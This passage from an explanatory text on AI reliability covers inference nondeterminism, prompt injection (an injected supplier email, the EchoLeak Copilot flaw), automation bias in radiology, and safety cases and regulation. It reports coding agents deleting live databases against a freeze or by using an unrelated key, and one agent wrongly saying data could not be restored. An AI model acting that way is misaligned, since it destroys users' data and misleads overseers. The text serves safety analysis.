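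Some users suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power. The company told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but it denies deliberately making its models worse. Either way, users had reason to object to unannounced changes. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes a user who pointed out that Anthropic had published benchmark results obtained with an older set of instructions.

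### Different answers at temperature zero

Language models can also answer the same request differently even when the configuration stays the same. Setting the temperature to zero removes the deliberate randomness but doesn't guarantee identical answers. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, explains why.

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. If a computer keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

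Thinking Machines shows that repeating one matrix multiplication on the same data gives exactly the same result every time, and so does running a whole model on exactly the same set of requests. The unpredictable order in which a GPU's cores finish, a common explanation for varying outputs, is therefore not the main cause.

A server handles several users' requests in a *batch*. In a large batch, each core can calculate its own sums from start to finish. In a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then combines the parts, which changes the order of the additions. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so other people's requests can change the rounding in yours. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also identifies varying batch sizes as the largest cause.

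Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are right, but a difference of one token can change the rest of the answer.

Using the same order of additions whatever the batch size fixes this. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical, but generation is slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved version.

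Rounding differences can also affect training. In reinforcement learning, one program often generates a model's answers while another updates the model's weights, and the two can calculate slightly different probabilities from the same weights. In one Thinking Machines experiment, training collapsed partway through without a correction for this difference, but ran smoothly when the two programs calculated identical probabilities.

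This fix lets an engineer reproduce a failure, and it would remove one source of variation from the consistency measurements described earlier, but it does not make a model more accurate.

### Tools, memory and instructions from strangers

An agent's configuration includes its tools, memory and permissions, and a fault in any of them can turn a wrong guess into a harmful action. A tool may return an ambiguous result. For example, an empty list from a database can mean that no records match or that the search failed. Memory can lose something important, as Claude Code's did, or keep something false. An agent with excess permissions can make changes its task never required.

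Models that read text from outside are also at risk of *prompt injection*, in which someone puts instructions into the text, hoping that the model will obey them. Suppose an accountant asks an agent to summarise emails from suppliers, and one email contains an instruction to forward last month's invoices to an unknown address. The model receives the accountant's request and the emails as one sequence of tokens. Developers can label the emails as data and train the model to ignore commands in them, but this does not guarantee that it will.

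*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft has since fixed. A specially written email could make the assistant expose private data without the user clicking on anything. The same kind of attack on a chatbot without tools might produce only a misleading answer, but an agent might run code or send files. A company that gives its agent access to email needs new tests, because the old ones did not include messages from people trying to manipulate the agent.

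### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes, but the agent was still able to make them. It then told him that he could not restore the data, but he did.

When questioned, the agent wrote that it had panicked after the database returned empty results. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a model can generate a plausible explanation without any record of why it acted. Replit's later changes addressed what the agent could do. The company automatically separated test databases from live ones, improved its tools for restoring data and began work on a mode that would let the agent plan without changing anything.

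The second deletion happened on 24 April 2026. The coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, whose software serves car rental companies. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the agent was working on a test version of the software when it had a problem with its login details, and it tried to fix the problem by deleting the storage volume that held the database. It found a digital key in an unrelated file and used it to send the command to Railway, the company that hosted the data.

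Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, said the company had been using the best model on sale, with explicit safety rules. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Crane blamed the systems around the model more than the model's decision. Railway's account supports much of this. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the key gave access to everything in the account, although Railway also offered keys limited to one project or environment. Users could undo a volume deletion made through Railway's website for 48 hours, but a deletion through the API took effect at once.

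The deletion also made the customer's backups look unavailable. PocketOS began rebuilding its records from payments, calendars and emails, and early messages from Railway suggested the data was lost, as Tom's Hardware reported. Railway then recovered the database. It keeps separate backups at another site for disasters, and it has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API.

Such accidents have continued. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported in September that an agent in Claude Code had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. News stories cannot show how often this happens, but a company that lets an agent delete its files should plan for accidental deletions.

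### Matching the safeguard to the fault

No single safeguard would have caught all these faults.

| Practice | What it involves | Fault it could have caught or limited |
|---|---|---|
| Version pinning | A customer fixes the versions and settings it uses, and tests new ones before switching | Lower default effort in Claude Code |
| Canary release | A company gives a change to a small share of users and checks the results before going further | Thai and Chinese characters in English answers |
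| Production evaluation | A company regularly sends test questions through the live service | Requests sent to the wrong servers |
| Rollback | A company keeps the previous version ready and returns to it when trouble appears | The length instruction, which Anthropic withdrew after four days |
| Least privilege | An agent gets only the permissions its task requires | The PocketOS deletion |

Customers can pin only the parts of a configuration that they control. A team that had set Claude Code's effort to high would have avoided the lower default, but it could not have pinned the software on Anthropic's servers in August 2025. Providers may also substitute one model for another. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that an automatic safety system had switched the developer to Claude Opus 4.8 beforehand, which may have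 contributed to the accident. A customer who stays on an old version also misses later fixes.

A canary release needs a measurement that can detect the fault. Suppose a change causes a previously unseen fault, stray characters in one answer in 1,000. A canary group that receives 3,000 answers has a 95 percent chance of getting at least one with stray characters, which simple software can look for. Anthropic added a check for unexpected characters after the incident. The reasoning bug would have needed a longer trial, because it appeared only after users left a session for an hour and returned. Anthropic now plans waiting periods and gradual releases for changes that could make Claude Code less capable.

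Evaluating a live service also requires more than an average score. In early August 2025, about four out of 500 test questions sent through Anthropic's live service would have gone to the wrong servers. If Anthropic had recorded which server answered each question, it could have seen the mistake without waiting for the score to fall. Running the same calculation on different chips could have exposed the compiler bug, because the code gave correct results on ordinary processors.

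A rollback restores the earlier configuration, which may have its own faults. It can take a day, as OpenAI's did after the sycophantic update. Rolling back an agent's software also does not restore files the agent has deleted. To recover those, a company needs backups that the agent cannot access, or a delay before deletions become final.

If the key at PocketOS had worked only in the test environment, Railway's servers would have refused the command, whatever the agent had decided. Railway now also offers agents a fixed set of tools. An agent can still misuse a tool it is allowed to use, so Abdelwahab goes too far in saying that this makes it impossible for an agent "to go rogue". The accountant's assistant, for example, needs to read private emails, and if it also sends replies, an attacker whose prompt injection succeeds could use both permissions to steal data. The company could reduce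 the danger by letting the assistant write only to known suppliers, but one of those suppliers may have sent the malicious email.

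## When people are relied on to catch errors

The company could also make the accountant approve every email before the assistant sends it. Many organisations depend on checks like this. For example, a radiologist confirms what software found in a scan, or a programmer reads an agent's code. Whether the check works depends on the quality of the AI system and on how people use it, and these can vary independently.

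*Appropriate reliance* means depending on a system as much as the evidence justifies in a given case. *Over-reliance*, or *automation bias*, means accepting its output despite good reason to check or reject it. *Under-reliance*, or *algorithm aversion*, means ignoring output the user should have accepted. Someone can rely appropriately on a poor system by checking everything, or over-rely on an excellent one. A single bad outcome does not prove over-reliance, because accepting a wrong answer may be reasonable when the system is right 99 times in 100 and the user has no way to check.

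Both kinds of mistake affect the final result. Suppose a system is right on a share $a$ of cases. A reviewer corrects a share $d$ of its errors but changes a share $s$ of its right answers to wrong ones. The share of final answers that are wrong is

$$(1-a)(1-d) + a\,s$$

If the system is right 95 percent of the time and the reviewer corrects 80 percent of its errors without introducing any, 1 percent of final answers are wrong. If the reviewer also changes 6 percent of the right answers to wrong ones, 6.7 percent of final answers are wrong, compared with 5 percent for the system alone.

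### The argument for a human reviewer

People who believe that a human reviewer makes an unreliable system safe usually assume four things:

1. The reviewer can detect the system's errors.
2. The reviewer has time to do so.
3. The reviewer has the authority to act.
4. The reviewer does not share the system's blind spots.

They conclude that hardly any errors will get past both. The Uber crash suggests that the argument needs a fifth premise, that the reviewer is paying attention. Uber's operator was free to brake, but she was looking at her phone.

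### Detecting wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested the first premise on 27 radiologists. Each read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) and placed them in standard categories of suspicion. The researchers showed them a suggested category for each mammogram and said it came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

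| Radiologists' experience | Right answers when the suggestion was right | Right answers when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the gap from about 60 to 37 percentage points, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. All three groups also rejected correct suggestions about one time in five and gave a wrong answer instead.

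The gap is between performance with bad advice and with good advice, so it probably overstates the harm of bad advice compared with no advice. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, adds that the AI system was simulated, made far more errors than products in clinical use, and affected no real patients. However, the high error rate could have made the radiologists more suspicious than they would be of a system that is almost always right.

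Experienced readers did better in a smaller experiment. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in arteries) in 20 brain scans, with and without AI. When the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable fell from 63 percent without AI to 23 percent with it. For very experienced readers, the share stayed at 63 percent, though each figure is based on only 30 ratings.

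Doctors can also make too little use of good advice. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. The median score was 76 percent for doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 and 74 percent for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The trial did not establish why the doctors gained so little. A radiologist can check a marked spot on a mammogram by looking at it, but checking a diagnosis can take as much reasoning as making one. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to output that is harder to check, which doesn't fit the GPT-4 result well. When output is hard to check, people may rely on it either too much or too little.

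### Shared blind spots, time and authority

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eye movements of ten British breast-screening readers as they read 60 cases, first without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71 percent without AI and 39 percent with it. At these rates, if an AI system missed 10 cancers in 100, readers would miss about 3 of those 10 when working alone and about 6 when using the AI. The fourth premise can therefore become false as soon as the reviewer sees the system's output, which makes the reviewer and the system more likely to fail on the same case.

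The readers looked slightly less actively at these cancers when they had the AI, with 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. This change is small compared with the large fall in detection, so it may not be the main explanation. On the 14 cases where the AI raised a false alarm, the readers' specificity improved from 21 to 39 percent. The readings with the AI always came second, so other differences between the two rounds may have contributed.

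Even without AI, the readers missed 29 percent of the cancers that the AI missed. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* counts an answer as automation bias whenever it matches the AI's wrong suggestion, so its count would include some mistakes the readers would have made anyway.

Checking also takes time. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that cases with four or more AI marks took 34 seconds to read, compared with 25 seconds for cases with none. Over 300 such cases, the difference is 45 minutes. Cases with many marks may be harder to read anyway, but a clinic that buys AI to save time still has to allow time for checking the marks. An agent can delete a database in nine seconds, as happened at PocketOS, so a person has to review such an action before the agent takes it.

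There is less direct evidence about authority. A loan officer cannot correct a score that her manager has ordered her to follow, even if she clearly sees the error. A doctor may have formal authority but little incentive to use it. Sánchez notes that a doctor may be liable for a misdiagnosis after following wrong advice, or for ignoring advice that was right. Someone who signs without reading can also satisfy a rule requiring a human reviewer, which is a problem for the legal duties of oversight covered in the next section.

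### Skill after regular use of AI

Reviewers may become worse at detecting errors if they get used to help. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to mark possible growths in the bowel. After its introduction, doctors worked with or without the AI depending on the date. The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

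The researchers did not randomly assign patients to the periods before and after, so something other than AI may have caused the decline. The later patients included more men, who have more adenomas, but were slightly younger, which would lower the rate. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that other differences between the patients probably remained, and that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, so the growths that doctors missed may mainly have been the less dangerous ones.

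A later Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of AI use, measuring how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. Among experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3 percent before and 27.2 percent after. Inexperienced doctors had a higher rate while they used the AI, but showed no significant lasting change.

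The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the last phase, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. Their result is less reassuring than it looks, because the interval for experienced doctors is consistent with a fall to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the fall among the Polish doctors. Loss of skill is a plausible risk, but these two studies do not settle whether it is common or lasting.

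### Why AI helped in Swedish breast screening

The best evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from a randomised trial of 105,934 Swedish women. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that radiologists detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening with AI, compared with 73.8 percent without it. Specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 percent less common with AI, a difference that could be due to chance.

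In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe a workflow that differed greatly from an experiment in which one radiologist sees a suggested answer. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read each examination that scored 10, about a tenth of the total, and one read each of the others. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. They looked at the images first without the AI's marks and then, for scores of 8 or more, with them. They could refer doubtful cases to a meeting of two radiologists. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

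In earlier studies, 87 to 90 percent of the cancers detected at screening were in examinations with a score of 10. The AI therefore directed the second reader to the women most likely to have cancer, and the number of readings fell by 44 percent. But the radiologists knew the score during their first look, so that judgement was not fully independent.

These results are compatible with automation bias. Suppose 100 women have cancer and the AI flags 90 of them. Without AI, radiologists find 67 of those 90 and 7 of the other 10, or 74 in all. With AI, they find 76 of the 90 but only 4 of the other 10, or 80 in all. Detection improves overall but worsens for women whose cancer the AI misses. These numbers are invented, but they roughly match the trial's totals and the British readers' results on missed cancers.

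The trial tested the whole workflow, so it cannot show which part made the difference. It used one AI product, and one unit read all the images. But *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* describes a German study of 463,094 women that also found higher detection with AI, at 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women compared with 5.7 without it. According to Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, American clinics widely adopted an older generation of detection software before studies of hundreds of thousands of women failed to find the expected benefit.

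### Failed review and no review

In 2025, a report that Deloitte Australia had prepared for the government turned out to contain references to works that do not exist and an invented quotation from a court. Pan and colleagues describe these as apparent AI errors. The firm's review failed to catch them before the report was delivered, although anyone there could have found them by looking up the sources.

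Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, discounts for people travelling because of a death in the family. No employee had a chance to correct the answer before the passenger saw it. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible. The airline had argued that the passenger could have found the right rule elsewhere on its website. That would in effect make the customer the reviewer, even though customers have no particular reason to suspect an error and it isn't their job to check the airline's answers.

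Deloitte needed someone to open every source its report cited. Air Canada needed to add a check, such as having an employee confirm answers about refunds, or to limit the chatbot to quoting the published rules.

### What helps reviewers

Pesapane, a breast radiologist, recommends that doctors form their own judgement before they see the AI's. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, went further by hiding the AI's results from radiologists during their reading. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports that one radiologist plus the AI found 261 cancers, compared with 250 for two radiologists. Forming a judgement first can also make people reluctant to change it. One untested explanation for the GPT-4 result is that doctors dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted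 their first impression.

An AI system that shows its uncertainty can help reviewers decide what to check more closely. Dratsch suggested displaying the probability of each possible answer (ITN, 2023). This helps only if the probabilities are well calibrated and people act on them. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a chest X-ray study in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after learning that the system was unreliable.

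Explanations have had mixed results too. Human-AI Coevolution, an online bibliography, lists a simulation in which six radiologists showed automation bias in 36 percent of misleading cases. That rate roughly halved when highlighting showed them which parts of the image had influenced the AI. However, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce the bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers.

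Training alone is not enough either. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 doctors who had each completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those given advice with serious errors planted in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those given the advice without the errors. The course may have helped somewhat, but the trial can't show whether it did because all the doctors had taken it.

An organisation can plant errors in the same way to measure its own reviewers, provided it corrects any they miss before anyone acts on them. If a reviewer catches 45 of 60 planted errors, the catch rate is 75 percent, give or take about 11 percentage points. If the system is wrong in 5 percent of cases, errors would then get past the reviewer in about 1.25 percent of all cases. The planted errors have to resemble real ones and be rare enough that reviewers don't become unusually alert. Some should be omissions,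 such as an unmarked cancer, because a reviewer who is good at rejecting false alarms may still miss problems the system didn't flag.

The rate at which reviewers overrule the system is easier to measure but much harder to interpret. As Sánchez notes, a rate near zero could mean that the reviewers accept everything or that the system is nearly always right.

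## Arguing that a system is fit for use

A hospital that knows how many errors its reviewers catch still has to decide whether that rate is good enough. An *assurance case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is fit for a stated use. Engineers call it a *safety case* when it concerns safety. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and the practice has since spread to aircraft, cars and healthcare.

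A good case has five parts. The *claim* states what the system will do. The *context* gives the operating envelope and configuration the claim covers. The *evidence* is test results, field records and reviews, and the *argument* explains why this evidence supports the claim. The *stated doubts*, or *defeaters*, are specific reasons the claim might be false. For example, "all the test scans came from one hospital" is a defeater for a claim about every hospital.

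### The York method

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) explains how to build a safety case for a machine-learning component. The method, from the University of York, has six stages, and a team using it writes part of the safety argument at the end of each one.

| Stage | What the team does | What it must produce |
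|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decides which of the whole system's safety requirements the component has to meet | A list of those requirements |
| 2. Safety requirements | Turns them into measurable targets for performance and robustness | The targets, and a check by experts or simulation that they are the right ones |
| 3. Data management | Specifies, collects and checks the data | Justified data requirements, three separate data sets, a log of decisions and the results of the checks |
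| 4. Model learning | Trains several models and chooses one | The model, a development log and internal test results |
| 5. Verification | Checks the model against every target, using data its developers have not seen | A result for each target, and a log showing how the team kept the data separate |
| 6. Deployment | Puts the model into the full system and tests it there | A log of expected errors, and test results from realistic scenarios |

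The second stage can be harder than it looks because a car may have to identify pedestrians at a crossing 50 metres away, but a vision model only draws boxes on pictures. In one example, the model's target is that no box is more than 10 percent larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. Someone has to justify the claim that this target is strict enough to keep pedestrians safe.

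In the third stage, the people who collect the verification data look for realistic ways to make the model fail. They hide these examples from the developers, who might otherwise fix only those cases and not the underlying weakness. In the sixth stage, the team designs the rest of the system to tolerate the model's mistakes. For example, if a pedestrian disappears from the model's output for a few frames, the car can assume the person is still there.

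Hawkins and colleagues assume that the system's own safety requirements are correct, and leave engineers to justify this elsewhere. A car missing the same requirement as Uber's could therefore pass all six stages if the hazard analysis had overlooked jaywalkers. They also wrote the method mainly for models trained once on labelled examples, so it fits an image classifier much better than an agent with memory and tools. The method requires monitoring after release but leaves most of the detail to other guidance. In *Implementing requirements using ML*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson list four things to monitor: the model's inputs, surroundings, internal state and outputs.

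### A small case: flagging urgent scans

Suppose a hospital takes 40,000 head scans a year, and 2,000 of them show bleeding. Radiologists read the scans in order of arrival. The hospital wants to use a classifier to flag scans with suspected bleeding so that radiologists can read those first.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Radiologists will find bleeding sooner, and will miss no more of it than before |
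| Context | Adult patients, the hospital's two scanners, one version of the classifier at a fixed threshold, and a radiologist who reads every scan within four hours |
| Evidence | On scans the developers had never seen, the classifier flagged 380 of 400 with bleeding and 140 of 2,000 without. In a four-week silent trial it flagged about 12 scans a day |
| Argument | The classifier finds nearly all bleeding, radiologists have time to read 12 flagged scans a day promptly, and they will find the bleeding it misses |
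| Stated doubt | Radiologists may read unflagged scans less carefully |

The test results support the first step of the argument well. The classifier flagged 95 percent of the scans with bleeding (95 percent confidence interval: about 92 to 97 percent). The weakest inference is that radiologists will find the bleeding the classifier misses, because the hospital has no evidence for this.

At that rate, the classifier will miss about 100 scans with bleeding a year. If radiologists would have found 90 of them without the software but find only 70 when they see no flag, 20 more patients will go undiagnosed. Testing the classifier alone would not reveal this. The doubt should be taken seriously because the British breast-screening readers found far fewer of the cancers that their AI missed.

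The hospital could test the inference by mixing unflagged old scans with known bleeding into the radiologists' normal work. It could also drop the second half of the claim and promise only that radiologists will find bleeding sooner. That claim would be easier to defend, but the 20 patients would still go undiagnosed.

Replacing either scanner would void the case, because the new images might look different to the classifier and the 95 percent figure might no longer apply. Pan and colleagues recommend listing such changes in the case in advance as *refresh triggers*. When the new scanner arrives, the hospital should switch off the flags and return to reading scans in order of arrival until it has repeated the test.

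### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel touched a hot pipe. All 14 people aboard died. The Nimrod's safety case had been finished the year before. In the speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the official inquiry, describes what was wrong with the safety case.

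The Nimrod's original manufacturers had written its safety case. The crews and engineers at the aircraft's base took no part, and very few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session, although 40 percent of the risks were still open or badly controlled, including the one that killed the crew. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes the inquiry's finding that the work cost more than £400,000 and that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the aircraft was getting old and the RAF was using it more heavily.

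The Nimrod case is the standard example of *confirmation bias*, in which people look for evidence that supports a conclusion they have already reached. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that the engineer Nancy Leveson has long objected to safety cases because of this bias. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) describes research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a case without it. Even Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, two of whom helped to write AMLAS, accept the objection as credible.

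Haddon-Cave recommended calling the documents "risk cases", to remind people that their purpose is to manage risk. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. A new name would probably not have prevented the loss of the Nimrod. Explicit defeaters are a better remedy because they give a reviewer specific doubts to check. But listing doubts is useless if officials can approve the system without resolving them, so an independent reviewer needs the power to withhold approval while a serious doubt remains open. Defence Equipment & Support, the ministry's procurement body, records that Britain created the Military Aviation Authority after the inquiry to regulate military flying independently.

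Another objection is that people write the case instead of making the system safe. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "paperwork culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments but do little of the work that would make them true. AMLAS carries some of this risk, since it produces 34 pieces of evidence according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies it to emergency braking for pedestrians. A hospital could complete all of this paperwork without finding out whether its radiologists miss bleeding on unflagged scans.

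Haddon-Cave nevertheless calls safety cases "invaluable" when they are short and the people who operate the equipment help to write them. A case can also lead to more testing. AMLAS requires at least one test or proof for every safety requirement, so a requirement without a result is easy to spot.

### Confidence without a number

Some researchers have proposed calculating how confident a reader should be in a case's conclusion. This is difficult to do reliably. For example, an argument might need 20 statements to be true, each with a probability of 95 percent. If the statements are independent, the chance that all 20 are true is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36 percent. If they are either all true or all false, the chance is 95 percent. Usually nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, and the probabilities assigned to the statements are often guesses.

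*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a NASA study, found little evidence that any of the proposed calculations would give trustworthy results in practice. Supporters of the calculations usually offered an example that gave a plausible answer, but no experiment.

This is a good reason to distrust a single confidence score, but it doesn't make the case worthless. The hospital can still give an interval for the classifier's detection rate and say that it has no figure for the radiologists. An overall score would hide that difference. People who decide without writing a case have the same uncertainty, and nobody else can inspect their reasoning.

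### AI developers' safety cases

Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their safety policies, and researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have published outline cases for particular dangers. In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report arguing that the risk of catastrophe from its models sabotaging human efforts was very low but not negligible. METR reviewed the report and agreed with this conclusion but disagreed with parts of the argument.

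Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering at York, think that most work on AI safety cases uses the term without enough of the substance behind it. They object to its focus on the decision to release a finished model. An aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not just because it passed its tests. A developer's safety case should likewise cover the choice of training data, the training itself and what happens after release.

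They also found an outline case in which the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. Test results alone could not support a claim that strong, because someone has to explain why a model that failed the tested tasks could not succeed at others. Another framework covers only disasters that cause billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths. Sycophancy like GPT-4o's could harm many people without reaching that threshold.

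In a November 2025 update, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* called developers' use of safety cases limited and inconsistent. It cited an OECD analysis of 20 organisations, few of which disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether their documented controls worked in practice. It also cited research showing that even leading firms often had no system for connecting real incidents to their safety documents.

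A hospital that builds a product on someone else's language model needs the developer's evidence about the model to complete its own case that the product is fit for use. But Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that developers do not give customers such cases. The hospital can test the model for its own use, but it cannot inspect how the developer trained it.

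### What standards and the law require

The main instruments differ in legal force and in the kind of evidence they call for.

| Instrument | Status | What it requires | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | An organisation assigns responsibility, describes the system's use and risks, measures the risks and acts on them | No fixed document |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary specification for road vehicles, published in 2024 | Engineers set safety requirements for AI components, control the data and monitor the system in use | An assurance argument with supporting evidence |
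| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law for high-risk systems | People can understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it | Design features and instructions |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law for high-risk systems | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life | Accuracy figures in the instructions, backed by technical documents |

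ISO/PAS 8800 is the only one of the four instruments in the table that explicitly calls for an assurance argument. The four activities in NIST's framework are Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) explains that Articles 14 and 15 belong to a group of duties, Articles 8 to 15, that also covers risk management, data and documentation.

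An argument would still help a company comply with the Act. Article 15 does not set a general accuracy threshold, so a bank has to explain why its loan model's accuracy is appropriate. Article 14 makes it possible for a loan officer to override the model, but a working override button is no evidence that she would notice when the model is wrong. The bank would need something like a test with planted errors to show that she would.

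These duties were to begin in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

*Harmonised standards* are supposed to supply the technical detail. A company that follows one can presume it meets the matching legal duty, but only after the EU has listed the standard in its Official Journal. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed their original deadline in 2025, and the European Commission gave the lack of standards as a reason for the postponement. In October 2025, prEN 18286 on quality management became the first draft to reach public comment. A draft carries no legal presumption, so a company that relies on one still has to justify its own reading of the law.

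### Learning from incidents

Evidence collected after release can confirm or undermine the case that a system is fit for use. Engineers in other industries use a *failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system*, or FRACAS, and Pan and colleagues recommend the same for AI. Staff report each failure along with the configuration in use. Engineers look for the cause and make a change to prevent a repeat. The team then checks whether the failure rate has fallen.

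Suppose the hospital's staff report 100 missed bleeds in the first year, and engineers find that the patient's head was tilted in 30 of them. The developer retrains the classifier on more scans of tilted heads. The retrained model needs a new verification test. The hospital should also compare the miss rate on scans of tilted heads before and after the change, since a fall in the overall rate could have another cause.

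As with car crashes, the hospital has to divide the number of reports by the amount of use. If staff report 100 misses among 2,000 scans with bleeding in the first year and 120 among 3,000 in the second, the miss rate has fallen from 5 to 4 percent. The count also depends on how many misses people notice and report. Pan and colleagues therefore consider public registries of AI incidents useful for finding similar cases and causes, but not for estimating failure rates.

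Reporting duties for AI are much less developed than those in aviation or medicine. Papakonstantinou and colleagues note that the United States has no standard, mandatory channel for reporting AI failures. The EU already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and similar duties for high-risk systems will follow. Reports would be far more useful if the law also required companies to state how much people had used the system.

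### The case for independent certification

A hospital choosing between two classifiers may find that both suppliers claim 95 percent accuracy and promise responsible development. Papakonstantinou and colleagues compare this to the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad ones discount every seller's claims. A supplier that spends heavily on testing therefore cannot charge more. They cite a survey of 56 venture-capital investors in which 73 percent thought that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices would probably do better financially, but only 14 percent rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good.

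Their remedy is certification by bodies independent of the AI industry. Certifiers would examine systems in real use and award higher levels for stronger evidence. To earn the higher levels, a system would need evidence that it benefits people, which none of the ten existing instruments they reviewed requires. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, covers how an organisation manages AI, not whether a product helps anyone.

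Papakonstantinou and colleagues answer several objections, including that companies cannot yet measure what a certifier would need to know. They reply that leading developers already have test results, monitoring logs and incident records that a certifier could check. This answer works for the lowest level. But much of that evidence is about models before release, and they criticise such evidence as a poor guide to results in real use, so the higher levels would need new field studies.

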